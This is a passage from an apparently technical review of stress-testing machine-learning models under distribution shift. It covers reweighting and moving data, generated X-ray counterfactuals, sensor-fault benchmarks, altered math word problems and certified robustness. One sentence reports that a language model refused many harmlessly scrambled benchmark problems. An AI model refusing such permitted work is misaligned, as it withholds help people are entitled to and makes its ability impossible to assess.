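| Error rate | 16% | Unknown |

Similarly, to raise the average brightness of a set of images, the projection adds the same amount to every pixel of every image. To change the average of a feature's square, it instead multiplies every value of the feature by a constant, and to set both the average and the average square, it shifts and scales the values.

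### Shifting a quantile

Four years earlier, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022) had applied the Wasserstein distance to quantiles in *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*. They argue that quantiles always exist, whereas some distributions have no finite average, and that experts in many fields already use quantiles. In one of their examples, economists expect a country's median wage to fall from $2,000 to $1,800 and want to know whether they can still trust their model.

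The smallest change to the distribution that lowers the median from $2,000 to $1,800 is to cut the pay of everyone between those figures to exactly $1,800 and leave all other pay unchanged. Nobody in the new population then earns strictly between $1,800 and $2,000, so the test cannot cover that range. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore require the new quantile function to be a continuous piecewise polynomial that never decreases, which a convex solver can find. Each variable's values keep their order, so the rank correlations between variables do not change.

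Researchers tested a small neural network that predicts whether sound waves will put out a fire, using data from 15,390 experiments. The network classified 94.26% of the validation data correctly. They moved the 80% quantile of airflow from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5, keeping the lower part of the distribution fixed. The network predicted more successful extinctions as airflow rose. Small shifts changed its predictions near 12 metres per second but not between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17. An engineer could use this to decide which predictions to treat with caution, although small shifts would be expected to change predictions near a model's decision boundary.

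Their second case was a formula for a river's highest annual water level. One input is a riverbed roughness coefficient, which is lower for rough, overgrown beds. Il Idrissi and colleagues widened its range from 20–50 to 5–65 and changed three other inputs at the same time. The average level and the middle 95% of levels barely moved, but the maximum rose steeply. It rose because the water's height above the downstream level is proportional to the roughness coefficient raised to the power −3/5. Lowering the coefficient from 20 to 5 therefore multiplies that height by 4^0.6 ≈ 2.3. The maximum is the important figure for someone designing flood defences, and they would have missed the change if they had looked only at the average.

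### Tests on incomes and clothing

Monteiro and Loubes applied their method to 48,842 rows of the Adult Income data, with 37 features. They trained four classifiers on 80% of the rows: gradient boosting, a decision tree, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes. In the remaining rows, they moved the averages of selected features and recorded the share of people each model predicted to have a high income.

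To compare features with different units, they used a scale from Bachoc and colleagues. A stress level of 0 leaves a feature's average unchanged, 1 raises it to the feature's original 95% quantile, and −1 lowers it to the 5% quantile. They tested 21 evenly spaced levels. The ends of this scale are extreme. If a feature is normally distributed, a level of 1 raises its average by 1.645 standard deviations, which requires a KL divergence of 1.645² / 2 ≈ 1.35. Doubling group B's share from 20% to 40% in the running example required only 0.105.

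The share of predicted high incomes rose with average age until the average was close to 50, and it rose clearly with education. Naive Bayes responded most to capital gains. Moving the average age or education changed nearly 10% of the predictions.

Monteiro and Loubes also compared moving with reweighting, using an XGBoost model. Education was the most influential feature under both methods. Reweighting gave a larger response to working hours, and the response to age peaked in middle age only when they moved the examples. They consider the peak more realistic. However, the two curves measure different things, so neither can be used to check the other. Reweighting towards older people also shifts marital status, jobs and working hours towards those of older people, while moving makes the same people older and leaves the rest of their records unchanged.

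The image test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, and a convolutional network with 91% accuracy. Brightening the images changed almost 20% of the predictions, while darkening them had little effect. At high brightness, the network predicted fewer sandals and sneakers and more ankle boots, trousers and bags. The test also clipped pixels to the valid range. Clipping bright pixels lowers the average, so the brightest images fall short of the stated target unless the evaluator increases λ.

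The fairness test measured disparate impact, the share of women whom the model predicts to have a high income divided by the same share for men. A value of 1 means the shares are equal. Raising the population's average capital gain, regardless of gender, moved the ratio closer to 1 without any change to the model.

The ratio can rise even if the gap between the groups stays the same. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 10% of women and 25% of men, so the ratio is 0.40. If the shift adds 30 percentage points to both, the shares become 40% and 55% and the ratio becomes 0.73, although the gap is still 15 points. A company could therefore pass a fairness audit by choosing a suitable test population, which Monteiro and Loubes call fairwashing. The method suits this problem because the ratio depends only on predictions and recorded gender, so the result is valid even if the true incomes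 are unknown.

### Missing labels

Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge that moved examples usually have no true labels, as do Il Idrissi and colleagues. The share of changed predictions is a poor substitute for an error rate. If a model changes its prediction for 10% of patients when everyone becomes five years older, some of those patients might have developed the disease by then, and their new predictions would be right. A model that ignored age would change no predictions and would look stable, even if the disease became much more common with age.

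The objection is weaker for images, because a brighter picture of a sandal still shows a sandal. If the original labels remain valid, the two published figures limit what the network's accuracy on the brightest images could be. The network was wrong on 9% of the original images, and 20% of its predictions changed after brightening. At least 11% of the images must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and at most 9% from wrong to right, so accuracy would be between about 71% and 89%. The researchers could have measured it directly by keeping the labels, at least for images in which clipping had not erased the garment. Tests that transform images or alter them with generative models also assume that the original labels remain valid.

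The river formula avoids the problem for a different reason. Engineers want the formula's output itself, so they don't need a label to see that the maximum has risen. They would still need measurements from a real river with a very rough bed to know whether the formula is accurate there.

### Impossible combinations

Monteiro and Loubes argue that staying close to the original distribution keeps the new one plausible. It does preserve some structure, since moving the average age by adding the same number to every age leaves all the variances and covariances unchanged. But covariances describe how features vary together on average, so preserving them does not rule out impossible individuals. Adding 20 years to every age turns an 85-year-old into a 105-year-old, and subtracting 20 turns a married 25-year-old engineer into a married 5-year-old engineer.

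Capital gains are an even clearer case, because most people in the Adult Income data have none. Raising the average by moving the examples gives them all a gain, and lowering it gives them negative gains, although the data record losses as a separate feature. The naive Bayes and fairness results for capital gains therefore describe populations unlike any real one. The airflow test has a similar weakness, because the sound waves produce the airflow. Changing the airflow without changing the frequency or the distance to the flame may describe an experiment nobody could carry out.

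Bachoc and colleagues objected that artificially moved examples ignore correlations and may be outliers. The objection about correlations applies when someone changes a feature for a few individuals, but not when everyone moves by the same amount. Even then, the moved examples may be outliers. Reweighting avoids this problem because every example in the new population is real.

The rule from bank stress tests offers a partial remedy. Suppose blood pressure rises by half a point per year of age. Reweighting the patients to be five years older also raises their average blood pressure by 2.5 points, but the ordinary move leaves it unchanged. An evaluator can correct this by replacing the squared distance with (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. For a change in average age, the minimization then gives

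x − y = (λ/2) Σe₁

where e₁ is the vector with 1 for age and 0 for everything else. Each year of extra age now comes with Σⱼ₁/Σ₁₁ units of feature j, which is the slope from a regression of that feature on age. Blood pressure rises by 2.5 points, as it should. If the features are normally distributed, this gives exactly the same distribution of features as reweighting does. It still doesn't supply labels, and it cannot prevent a 105-year-old.

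### Turning a sweep into a worst case

A sweep over 21 stress levels shows how a model responds to one feature. To turn it into a worst-case evaluation, someone has to choose a loss and take the maximum over both features and levels:

worst case of the sweep = max over j and τ of E[ℓ] under Q(j, τ)

Q(j, τ) is the projection for feature j at stress level τ. Searching for the worst case is easy for one feature at a time, but five features that can all shift together, with 21 levels each, have 21⁵, or about four million, combinations of levels. Monteiro and Loubes shifted education and working hours together and found that this increased the share of predicted high incomes. They reported the whole response and did not search for a worst case. With moved examples, an evaluator without labels could maximize only a quantity that doesn't require them, such as the share of changed predictions.

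Even the maximum covers only one population for each average. In the clinic, the closest population with an average age of 45 has an error of 16%. A population split evenly between ages 40 and 50 has the same average but an error of 12.5%, and one with 25% aged 30 and 75% aged 50 has an error of 20%. A manager who correctly forecasts an average age of 45 could therefore see an error above or below 16%.

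*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. One population is split evenly between −2 and 2, and another between −1 and 1. Both average zero, yet a classifier with a cutoff of 1.5 labels half of the first population positive and none of the second. The paper's method uses unlabeled data from the new setting, so it can match more than an average. It divides each feature, and the model's predictions, into ten bins and reweights the old data to match the share in every bin. Across several kinds of shift, its estimates of the model's error were 30–70% better than those of existing methods. An evaluator without new data could also state the share of patients in each age band, but that requires a much more detailed forecast than an average does.

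Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, found that the standard way to describe a shift in tabular data, comparing averages, can miss crucial information. They suggest splitting the population into clusters and describing a separate shift for each, for example when an advertising campaign affects groups of customers differently. The description is still fairly easy to understand if there are only a few clusters.

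*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) shows that, apart from some exceptional cases, the worst distribution within a KL budget is also a projection, the closest distribution to the data with a particular average loss. If an evaluator fixes the average age instead, the weights grow with age rather than with loss. The result is the population with the highest average age within the budget, whether or not the model does badly on older people. So an evaluator who chooses a population that a manager can recognize may miss another one, equally close to the data, on which the model does worse.

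## The case for generated and transformed test inputs

An evaluator may be able to name a shift without having any examples of it to reweight. Brightening an image changes its average pixel value, but a new scanner changes contrast, sharpness and texture together, and no column in the data describes how the same patient would have looked on it. The same problem arises with signals and text, such as when a sensor sticks or a question's numbers change. The evaluator can instead create the shifted inputs. Software can simulate the monitor failure in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example by adding an offset to every reading, without changing the patients or their diagnoses.

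### A family of transformations

Let T be a transformation of type k, such as blur or a stuck sensor, applied at severity s. The evaluator applies it to every test input, keeps the label and measures the average loss:

R(k, s) = E_P[ℓ(f(T_{k,s}(X)), Y)]

worst-case risk = max over k and s of R(k, s)

The uncertainty set is a list of populations, one for each combination of transformation type and severity. The evaluator has to run the model again on every altered input, but a short list requires no optimization. If a transformation changes the correct answer in a known way, the evaluator replaces Y with the new answer.

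The worst-case result depends on how the evaluator treats severity. Suppose that sensor drift raises a model's error to 11%, 13% and 27% at low, medium and high severity, while missing data raises it to 17%, 18% and 19%. Severe drift is the worst single condition, but if the evaluator averages over severity before taking the maximum, missing data is worse, at 18% against 17%. Taking the maximum over both shift type and severity is more cautious, but one extreme setting can then determine the result.

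### Changing the scanner in a chest X-ray

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked whether generated images predict performance on real ones. They used PadChest, which has more than 160,000 chest X-rays, to test pneumonia classifiers, and EMBED, which has more than 290,000 mammography images, to test classifiers that sort breast density into four categories.

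The generator is a neural network that compresses an image into latent variables, a set of numbers describing it, and rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image also depends on the recorded scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. To show how a patient's image would have looked on another scanner, the generator computes the original image's latent variables, replaces the scanner label, and rebuilds the image with the same latent variables, which should preserve the patient's anatomy. The generator was trained without diagnoses.

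The researchers trained three standard image architectures, with three random seeds each, on images from only one scanner type or one sex. They measured how each classifier's performance changed on the generated images and on real images from the other group. They matched the real images to the original test set by age and pneumonia status, or by breast density, so that differences in patient mix would not explain the change. For comparison, they applied five common alterations to the original images (gamma correction, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur), each at one fixed strength.

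The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between the change a test predicted and the real change. For chest X-rays, the change is in average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pneumonia images above the others. For mammograms, it is in AUC, another measure of ranking. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Real shift | Generated images | Best of the five common alterations |
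|---|---|---|
| To Philips scanners | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| To IDC scanners | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| To male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| To female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| To Philips scanners and male patients | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| To Philips scanners and female patients | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| To IDC scanners and male patients | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| To IDC scanners and female patients | 0.032 | 0.083 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
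| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The generated images had the lowest error in nine of the eleven shifts, even though the last column shows the best alteration for each row, chosen with hindsight. On PadChest, they predicted the direction of the change in performance in 83% of the combinations of model and shift when recorded sex changed, and in all of them when the scanner changed, alone or together with sex. On EMBED, they did so in 96%. Predicting the direction is a real test here because the classifiers did better on IDC scanners than on the ones they were trained on, which the common alterations failed to predict.

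The study is weaker evidence that generated images can help choose between classifiers. For scanner shifts, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93 but a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.49. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The study moved nine of the 18 classifiers to each scanner. If all nine got worse on Philips and all nine got better on IDC, a test that separated the two groups correctly but ordered the classifiers within each group at random would score about 0.53. So the generated images predicted which scanner would lower performance, but apparently not which classifiers would get worse by more on the same scanner. The rank correlation of 0.70 for recorded sex is too high to explain in this way.

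The comparison also favors the generator because it had trained on images from the target scanners and from both sexes, whereas blurring an image requires no such data. The generator method therefore cannot be applied to a scanner that has not yet produced any images. Stammel and colleagues reply that images whose scanner is recorded are easier to collect than a large, matched set with diagnoses. That is a fair point for rare diseases, where a hospital might wait years for enough confirmed cases.

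### Eight sensor faults

Changing a sensor's readings doesn't change what happens next in the world, so forecasting avoids much of the difficulty with labels. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested models that use the last 96 hours of readings to predict air pollution, a wind turbine's power, the state of an electricity transformer, or road traffic. They corrupted the readings and kept the true future values as the labels.

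| Fault | Strongest setting |
|---|---|
| Drift | Offset of 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Signal shrinks to a quarter of its size |
| Noise | Standard deviation equal to the signal's own |
| Spike | One reading off by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Part of the record slowed by a factor of 5 |
| Time compression | Part of the record resampled at a factor of 0.1 |
| Stuck sensor | Reading frozen for nearly the whole record |
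| Missing data | Gap covering about half the record |

Most of the faults affect up to half of the eligible sensors, while missing data affects all of them. For each fault, the score averages the squared error over severities from zero to the strongest setting and divides it by the error on clean data. The worst-scenario score is the largest of the eight ratios:

worst-scenario degradation = max over faults of (error with the fault / error on clean data)

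Dividing by the clean error cannot change which fault is worst for a given model, but it can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A has an error of 0.30 on clean data and 0.60 under its worst fault, while model B has 0.80 and 0.96. A's ratio is 2 and B's is 1.2, so B looks more robust even though A is more accurate both on clean data and under the worst fault.

This happened with the Beijing air pollution data. TSMixer, a simple neural network, had a lower ratio than a recurrent network called a GRU, but the GRU had the lower error both on clean data (0.281 against 0.359) and under its worst fault. On the transformer data, one model had the lowest ratio, another had the lowest clean error, and a third had the lowest error under faults. Absolute error is usually the better guide for an operator choosing a forecaster, because it measures how far off the plant's forecasts will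 be. The ratio is more useful for measuring how much a model depends on clean readings.

A ratio can also make an improvement look worse than it is. RevIN, a method that rescales each input record, lowered the average clean error on the transformer data by 0.045 and raised the average worst-fault error by 0.010. The worst-scenario ratio rose by 0.124, mostly because its denominator, the clean error, fell.

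An operator who chose a model by its ranking on clean data could still choose the wrong one. On the traffic data, PatchTST, a transformer-based model, had the lowest error on clean data, but ModernTCN, a convolutional model, did better under faults. The worst fault also depended on the task. When models predicted all seven electrical transformer variables 96 hours ahead, stuck sensors or missing data usually did the most damage. When the same architectures predicted only oil temperature, faults that altered the values, such as noise, did more.

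### Word problems with recomputed answers

Changing the numbers in a question changes its answer, so the evaluator needs a way to calculate the new one. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each word problem into a formula. In one problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The formula is a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2, which gives 72. The new version uses a = 30 and d = 5, so the girl sells a fifth as many in May and the answer is 36. The language model proposes the changes in wording, but ordinary code makes the edits and calculates the answer.

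Barker and colleagues started with 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-OSS, a model with downloadable weights from OpenAI, answered 1,885 of them correctly, and 732 of those led to new versions that passed all the automatic checks. GPT-OSS answered 87.8% of the new versions correctly, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma4 74.2%. The researchers report these scores as drops from 100%. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, no model's drop exceeded 3.4 percentage points.

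The 100% starting point is right only for GPT-OSS, since the other models may have got some of the same questions wrong. Gemma4 answered 1,627 of the original 2,000 correctly, so it got at most 86% of the 1,885 right. If the 732 questions were typical of the 1,885, its real drop was at most about 12 points, less than half the reported figure. Even GPT-OSS's drop may be partly a selection effect, because it could have answered some of the original questions correctly by luck.

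Another model did much better on a similar test. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a random sample of 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to change names and numbers. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 it solved only the altered version.

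Some rewrites are certain to preserve the answer but are unlike anything a user would type. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to undo each one. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the scrambled prompts, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of them. A refusal lowers the score just as a wrong answer does, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. The scrambled prompts are also very different from the natural shifts in user prompts that Seegmiller and Preum measured.

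### Proofs about every variant a generator can produce

Running a model on altered inputs tests only the ones that someone made. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, instead tried to prove that no permitted variant of an image would fool a classifier. Their generator G takes an image x and a latent vector z, and the permitted variants are

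S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Two networks, μ and σ, give the center and scale of the changes for that image, and δ is the budget. Joining the generator to the classifier produces one network whose input is z. A verification program then tries to prove that this network gives the correct label for every z within the budget.

The program replaces each curved function in the network with a region between straight lines that contains it. If the label is correct everywhere in the larger region, it is correct for the real network too. If the program finds an apparent failure, it checks whether the real network also fails. If the failure comes only from the straight lines, the program tightens them around that point and tries again.

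Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 handwritten digits that a small classifier had labeled correctly:

| Change | Proved at δ = 0.1 | Proved at δ = 0.2 | Proved at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

An image without a proof may still be safe, because the program stopped after 20 minutes. The proofs also limit the worst-case risk. If the classifier is right on 98% of the original images and has proofs for 76% of those, its error is at most about 26%, apart from sampling error, when each image is replaced by any of its permitted variants. Accuracy on sampled variants doesn't provide such a limit. Two classifiers trained in different ways scored 78.7% and 79.5% on generated sheared digits, but at δ = 0.1 Wu and colleagues could prove robustness for 37.0% of the images with the first and 73.8% with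 the second.

The guarantee covers only what the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that a generator trained well enough can usually produce an image within a small distance β of a real altered one, using a z of length at most α. But α may be larger than the budget δ. Even if it isn't, the classifier could get the real image wrong, because the proof covers only the generated image near it. The budget is also hard to interpret because σ(x) rescales it for every image, so δ = 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed angle of slant.

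Network size is another limit. The classifiers in the 2022 work were smaller than popular image networks, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) still used a handwritten-digit classifier for its benchmark of this kind. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses a less computationally demanding method, adding random noise to the latent variables and certifying a smoothed version of the classifier. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the smoothed classifier.

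### When the generator or the label is wrong

A generator can change more than the evaluator asked for. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard method for changing a finding in a chest X-ray also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) attributes such side effects to spurious correlations that generators learn. If a classifier then does worse, the evaluator cannot tell which change was responsible.

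An image generator can also fail to make the requested change. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used an image model to generate unusual pictures, such as animals with a specified number of legs, and rejected some of the results. The rejections are consistent with the model tending to produce familiar configurations, although some were for ambiguity or poor image quality.

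Stammel and colleagues' chest X-rays carry this kind of risk. In their test data, pneumonia was about three times as common with one manufacturer's scanners as with the other's (6.1% against 2.0%). A generator that had learned this association might add or remove faint signs of pneumonia when it changed the scanner, making the original label wrong. The researchers leave a review by radiologists to future work. Their comparison with real images is somewhat reassuring, because if the generator often erased the disease, its images would probably not have predicted better performance on IDC scanners.

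A label can be wrong even when a program calculates it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for a geometry problem whose answer is m + n, where m/n is a length in lowest terms. The template's code allows only denominators below 1,000. A triangle with sides 101, 110 and 40 meets the template's stated conditions, but the true denominator is 3,714,081. The code would therefore produce the wrong label and mark a correct answer wrong, unless the organizers screen out such cases.

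Defenders can point out that generators are improving. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reduces the unwanted changes to race and sex. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) reports more accurate counterfactuals than existing methods on three datasets, and uses them to detect a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. Wu and colleagues add that a failed proof can produce a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This is an advantage over reweighting, where the worst case is a set of weights. But a successful proof produces no image to inspect, so a generator that leaves out the dangerous changes will go unnoticed.

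### The worst case on a list

The worst case over eight sensor faults doesn't cover any other faults. Windmann and colleagues test one fault at a time, so they don't test a sensor that is both noisy and drifting. They describe the benchmark as a way to screen models, and say that a good score is not proof that a model is safe. A bad score is more informative, because a model that fails under ordinary noise has a weakness regardless of which faults were left out, and an engineer knows what to fix.

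Long lists have a different problem, because a template can generate more variants than anyone can test. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, compared random sampling with a search for difficult variants. For each variant, they measured how far the model's internal activations were from those on variants it had answered correctly, then changed one name or number at a time to increase that distance. With the same number of variants from 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, accuracy fell by these amounts from the original questions:

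| Model | Random variants | Searched variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

These are older models, but the result suggests that the small drop Kutakh measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 on random variants may be smaller than the drop a search would find. The search figures average over everything the search tried, so they aren't worst cases either. After six rounds, on at least half of the templates, Llama-3.1-8B was getting every variant in the search's current selection wrong. By that point the search is close to an adversarial test of single inputs, and it doesn't show how often users would ask such questions.

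## How large a shift to allow

Whatever kind of shift an evaluator allows, somebody has to decide how far it may go. Even a short list of sensor faults has a strongest setting. In the running example, the model is wrong on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, which makes up 20% of the data. If only group B's share can change, five budgets that all sound reasonable give very different results (the 8-point rise is invented):

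| Budget | Setting | Group B's largest share | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical radius | 95% confidence with 1,000 patients | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| Past changes | Largest yearly rise on record, 8 points | 28% | 12% |
| Log-odds | Change of at most 1 | 40.5% | 15.1% |
| Smallest group to protect | 20% of the data | 100% | 30% |
| Range of quantiles | Average raised to the 95% quantile | 100% | 30% |

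### Where the numbers come from

A statistical radius covers the gap between a sample and the population it came from. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing guarantees for robust training require this radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. A radius that shrinks this way protects against overfitting. If the clinic collected 100 times as many records, its worst-case error would fall from 10.6% to 10.1%, but next year's patients would differ from this year's just as much. Long and colleagues therefore add two terms to their threshold, one for sampling error and one for the shift. The sample size determines the first. The evaluator has to set the second from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or try several values.

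Setting the budget by the smallest group to protect is easier to explain to a manager, but it usually allows a very large shift. If the shifted population consists entirely of a group that makes up a fraction α of the data, its KL divergence from the original data is ln(1/α). That is 1.61 for a fifth of the data and 3.0 for the 5% used in the warfarin study, whereas doubling group B's share gives a divergence of only 0.105. This budget suits someone who wants every group to be served well, but it is much too pessimistic for forecasting next year's average. Li and colleagues add that the minimum group size should also depend on how much data there is relative to the complexity of the chosen attributes.

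A limit on log-odds is easy to convert into a rate when one variable shifts, but harder to picture with many parameters. In the experiment with face images, Thams and colleagues limited a vector of 31 changes to a length of 2. One parameter could change by 2, which would raise a 20% probability to 65%, or all 31 could change by 0.36, which would raise it to 26%.

The quantile scale from the income tests has a similar problem with yes-or-no variables. The 95% quantile of group membership is 1 whenever the group exceeds 5% of the data, so the scale ends at a clinic with nobody from group A.

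When records exist, past changes are the most defensible basis for deciding how large a shift to allow. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius, which limits the size of the shift, near a high quantile of forecast error under current conditions. A clinic could do the same with yearly changes in its patient mix, though ten years of records would give it only nine changes from which to estimate the quantile.

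Records of patient mix don't show whether error rates within the groups will change. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) partly addresses this with data from two projects that repeated the same studies at many sites. By the paper's measures, the shift in participants' recorded characteristics was an upper bound on the shift in how outcomes depended on them. Since researchers can measure the first shift at a new site before they know any outcomes, they could use it as the limit for the second. Relying on this bound in a hospital would be hard to justify, because a new treatment protocol can change outcomes without changing the patients.

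An evaluator can also name the allowed shifts and use a distance to limit their size. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the analyst list the directions in which a population may move, then limits its Wasserstein distance from the data. This measures several named shifts in the same unit, but someone still has to choose the limit.

### Risk curves and breaking points

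Since any single budget is open to argument, an evaluator can report the worst case for a range of them:

| KL budget | Only group shares change | Any reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.4% | 20.7% |
| 0.105 | 15% | 26% |
| 0.20 | 17.1% | 33% |
| 0.38 | 20% | 44% |
| 1.61 | 30% | 86% |

Both curves are steepest at zero, because a small budget raises the worst case in proportion to the square root of the budget. The initial rise is three times as large when any reweighting is allowed as when only the groups can be reweighted, because errors vary more between individual cases than between the groups. A reader who disagrees with the evaluator about the budget can look up another row.

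The same table can be read backwards from a breaking point, such as the clinic's limit of 15% error, to find the smallest shift that reaches it. Yu and colleagues consider such measures more intuitive than a shift budget fixed in advance, and they are more intuitive for a clinic that knows how much error it can tolerate.

But a breaking point is also a single number, and models with the same breaking point can perform differently. Suppose another model is wrong on 13% of group A and 18% of group B. Like the first model, it reaches 15% error when group B's share is 40%. The first model is better with today's patients (10% error against 14%) but much worse in a clinic with only group B patients (30% against 18%). Alpha-star, the smallest subpopulation size with acceptable loss, would not distinguish them either.

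Some breaking points also depend on choices that are easy to overlook. The stability criterion of Blanchet and colleagues needs no budget, but the evaluator must choose a penalty for moving examples and another for reweighting them. Doubling both penalties doubles every model's score.

A curve can also show how the effect depends on the direction of the shift. In a simulation of laboratory testing, Thams and colleagues found that slightly more testing reduced the model's loss, much more testing increased it, and a cut in testing was more harmful than an equal increase. With a limit of 2 in either direction, the worst case is a cut, so the evaluation gives only that result. A hospital that plans to test more would want the part of the curve that covers increases.

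### The warning threshold of 0.6

The s-value, exp(−KL) for the smallest shift that overturns a conclusion, also has a variable-specific version. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler define it by letting only the distribution of chosen variables E change. With Z as the loss minus the tolerable loss, it is

s_E = inf over λ of E_P[exp(λ E_P[Z | E])]

This is the general formula with each case's value replaced by the average among cases that share the same E. It cannot exceed the general s-value, because it allows fewer shifts. For the clinic, the general s-value is 0.988 and the s-value for group membership is 0.90. If the clinic could tolerate 31% error, the s-value for group membership would be 0, since even group B's error rate is below that.

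Based on their experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating any s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but they say the threshold should generally depend on the shift expected between settings.

An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.51, the same divergence produced by discarding 40% of the population. For a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the s-value is exp(−μ²/2σ²), so the warning applies whenever the mean is within about one standard deviation of zero.

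The rule is very strict when applied to error rates. A model with 10% error has a general s-value of 2√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 at a tolerance of 50%, so it would trigger the warning at any tolerance between 10% and 50%. If only group shares can change, it would trigger the warning at any tolerance up to 21.7%. Most clinics would want a tolerance below 21.7%, so they would get a warning about a model that might be adequate for them.

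A universal threshold is hard to justify because there is no reason to expect populations in different fields to typically shift by about the same KL divergence. The 0.6 threshold has no meaning comparable to that of the usual 5% threshold for p-values, which is also a convention but fixes how often a test raises a false alarm when its assumptions hold.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect s-values to be used mainly for ranking variables, which doesn't require a threshold. They studied an employment program with 722 participants and an estimated average effect of $820 on later earnings. For each variable, they plotted the smallest and largest effect that a shift of a given size could produce. The estimate was least stable under shifts in age, education and earlier earnings. The estimated effects in two parts of the same data were $1,637 and −$848. When they reweighted data mostly from the second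 part to match the averages of those three variables in the test data, their estimate was closer to the effect in the test data than it was without reweighting.

### Whether a larger distance means more harm

These budgets all limit the size of a shift, but size alone doesn't determine how much the error changes. Doubling group B's share from 20% to 40% raises the error to 15%, while reducing it to 4.3% lowers the error to 6.1%, even though both shifts have the same KL divergence from the original distribution.

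In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether the measured severity of a shift predicts how much it damages traffic forecasts. They ran two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three datasets without further training. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record speeds, and LargeST-SD records vehicle counts. In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a held-out cluster in another location. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of readings in each comparison, followed by the change in Chronos-2's error. Distances are comparable only within a row.

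| Dataset | Weekends | Off-peak hours | Other location |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 4.3, −2% | 6.8, −28% | 5.5, +19% |
| PEMS-BAY | 4.2, −51% | 7.4, −53% | 3.5, −20% |
| LargeST-SD | 55.1, +29% | 142.2, −34% | 92.6, −26% |

In every row, the largest shift made forecasting easier. The largest increase in error came from weekends in LargeST-SD, the smallest shift in its row. Severity and change in error had a rank correlation of −0.51 over all 18 combinations of model and setting. Averaging the two models gives −0.47 over nine settings, with a p-value of 0.20, so the study doesn't establish that larger shifts do less harm. But the distances used in this study were a poor guide to which shifts did harm, and two other measures of severity were no better.

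The first of three criteria was the change in error. The second was whether a shift changed the ranking of models. The ranking changed substantially only on LargeST-SD weekends, when a plain historical average became more accurate than both forecasters. The third was whether the added error could be reduced. Adapting Chronos-2 to recent readings raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes, while switching to the historical average at weekends lowered it to 21.6.

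Bishi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how these forecasters rescale their input. If every reading rises by 100 vehicles, the forecasts also rise by 100 and the error stays the same, but the distance is 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still −0.56 when they measured distances on rescaled readings. Off-peak traffic may also be easier to predict. When they judged the forecasters relative to the historical average, the correlation was near zero (0.02), though LargeST-SD weekends were still the worst setting.

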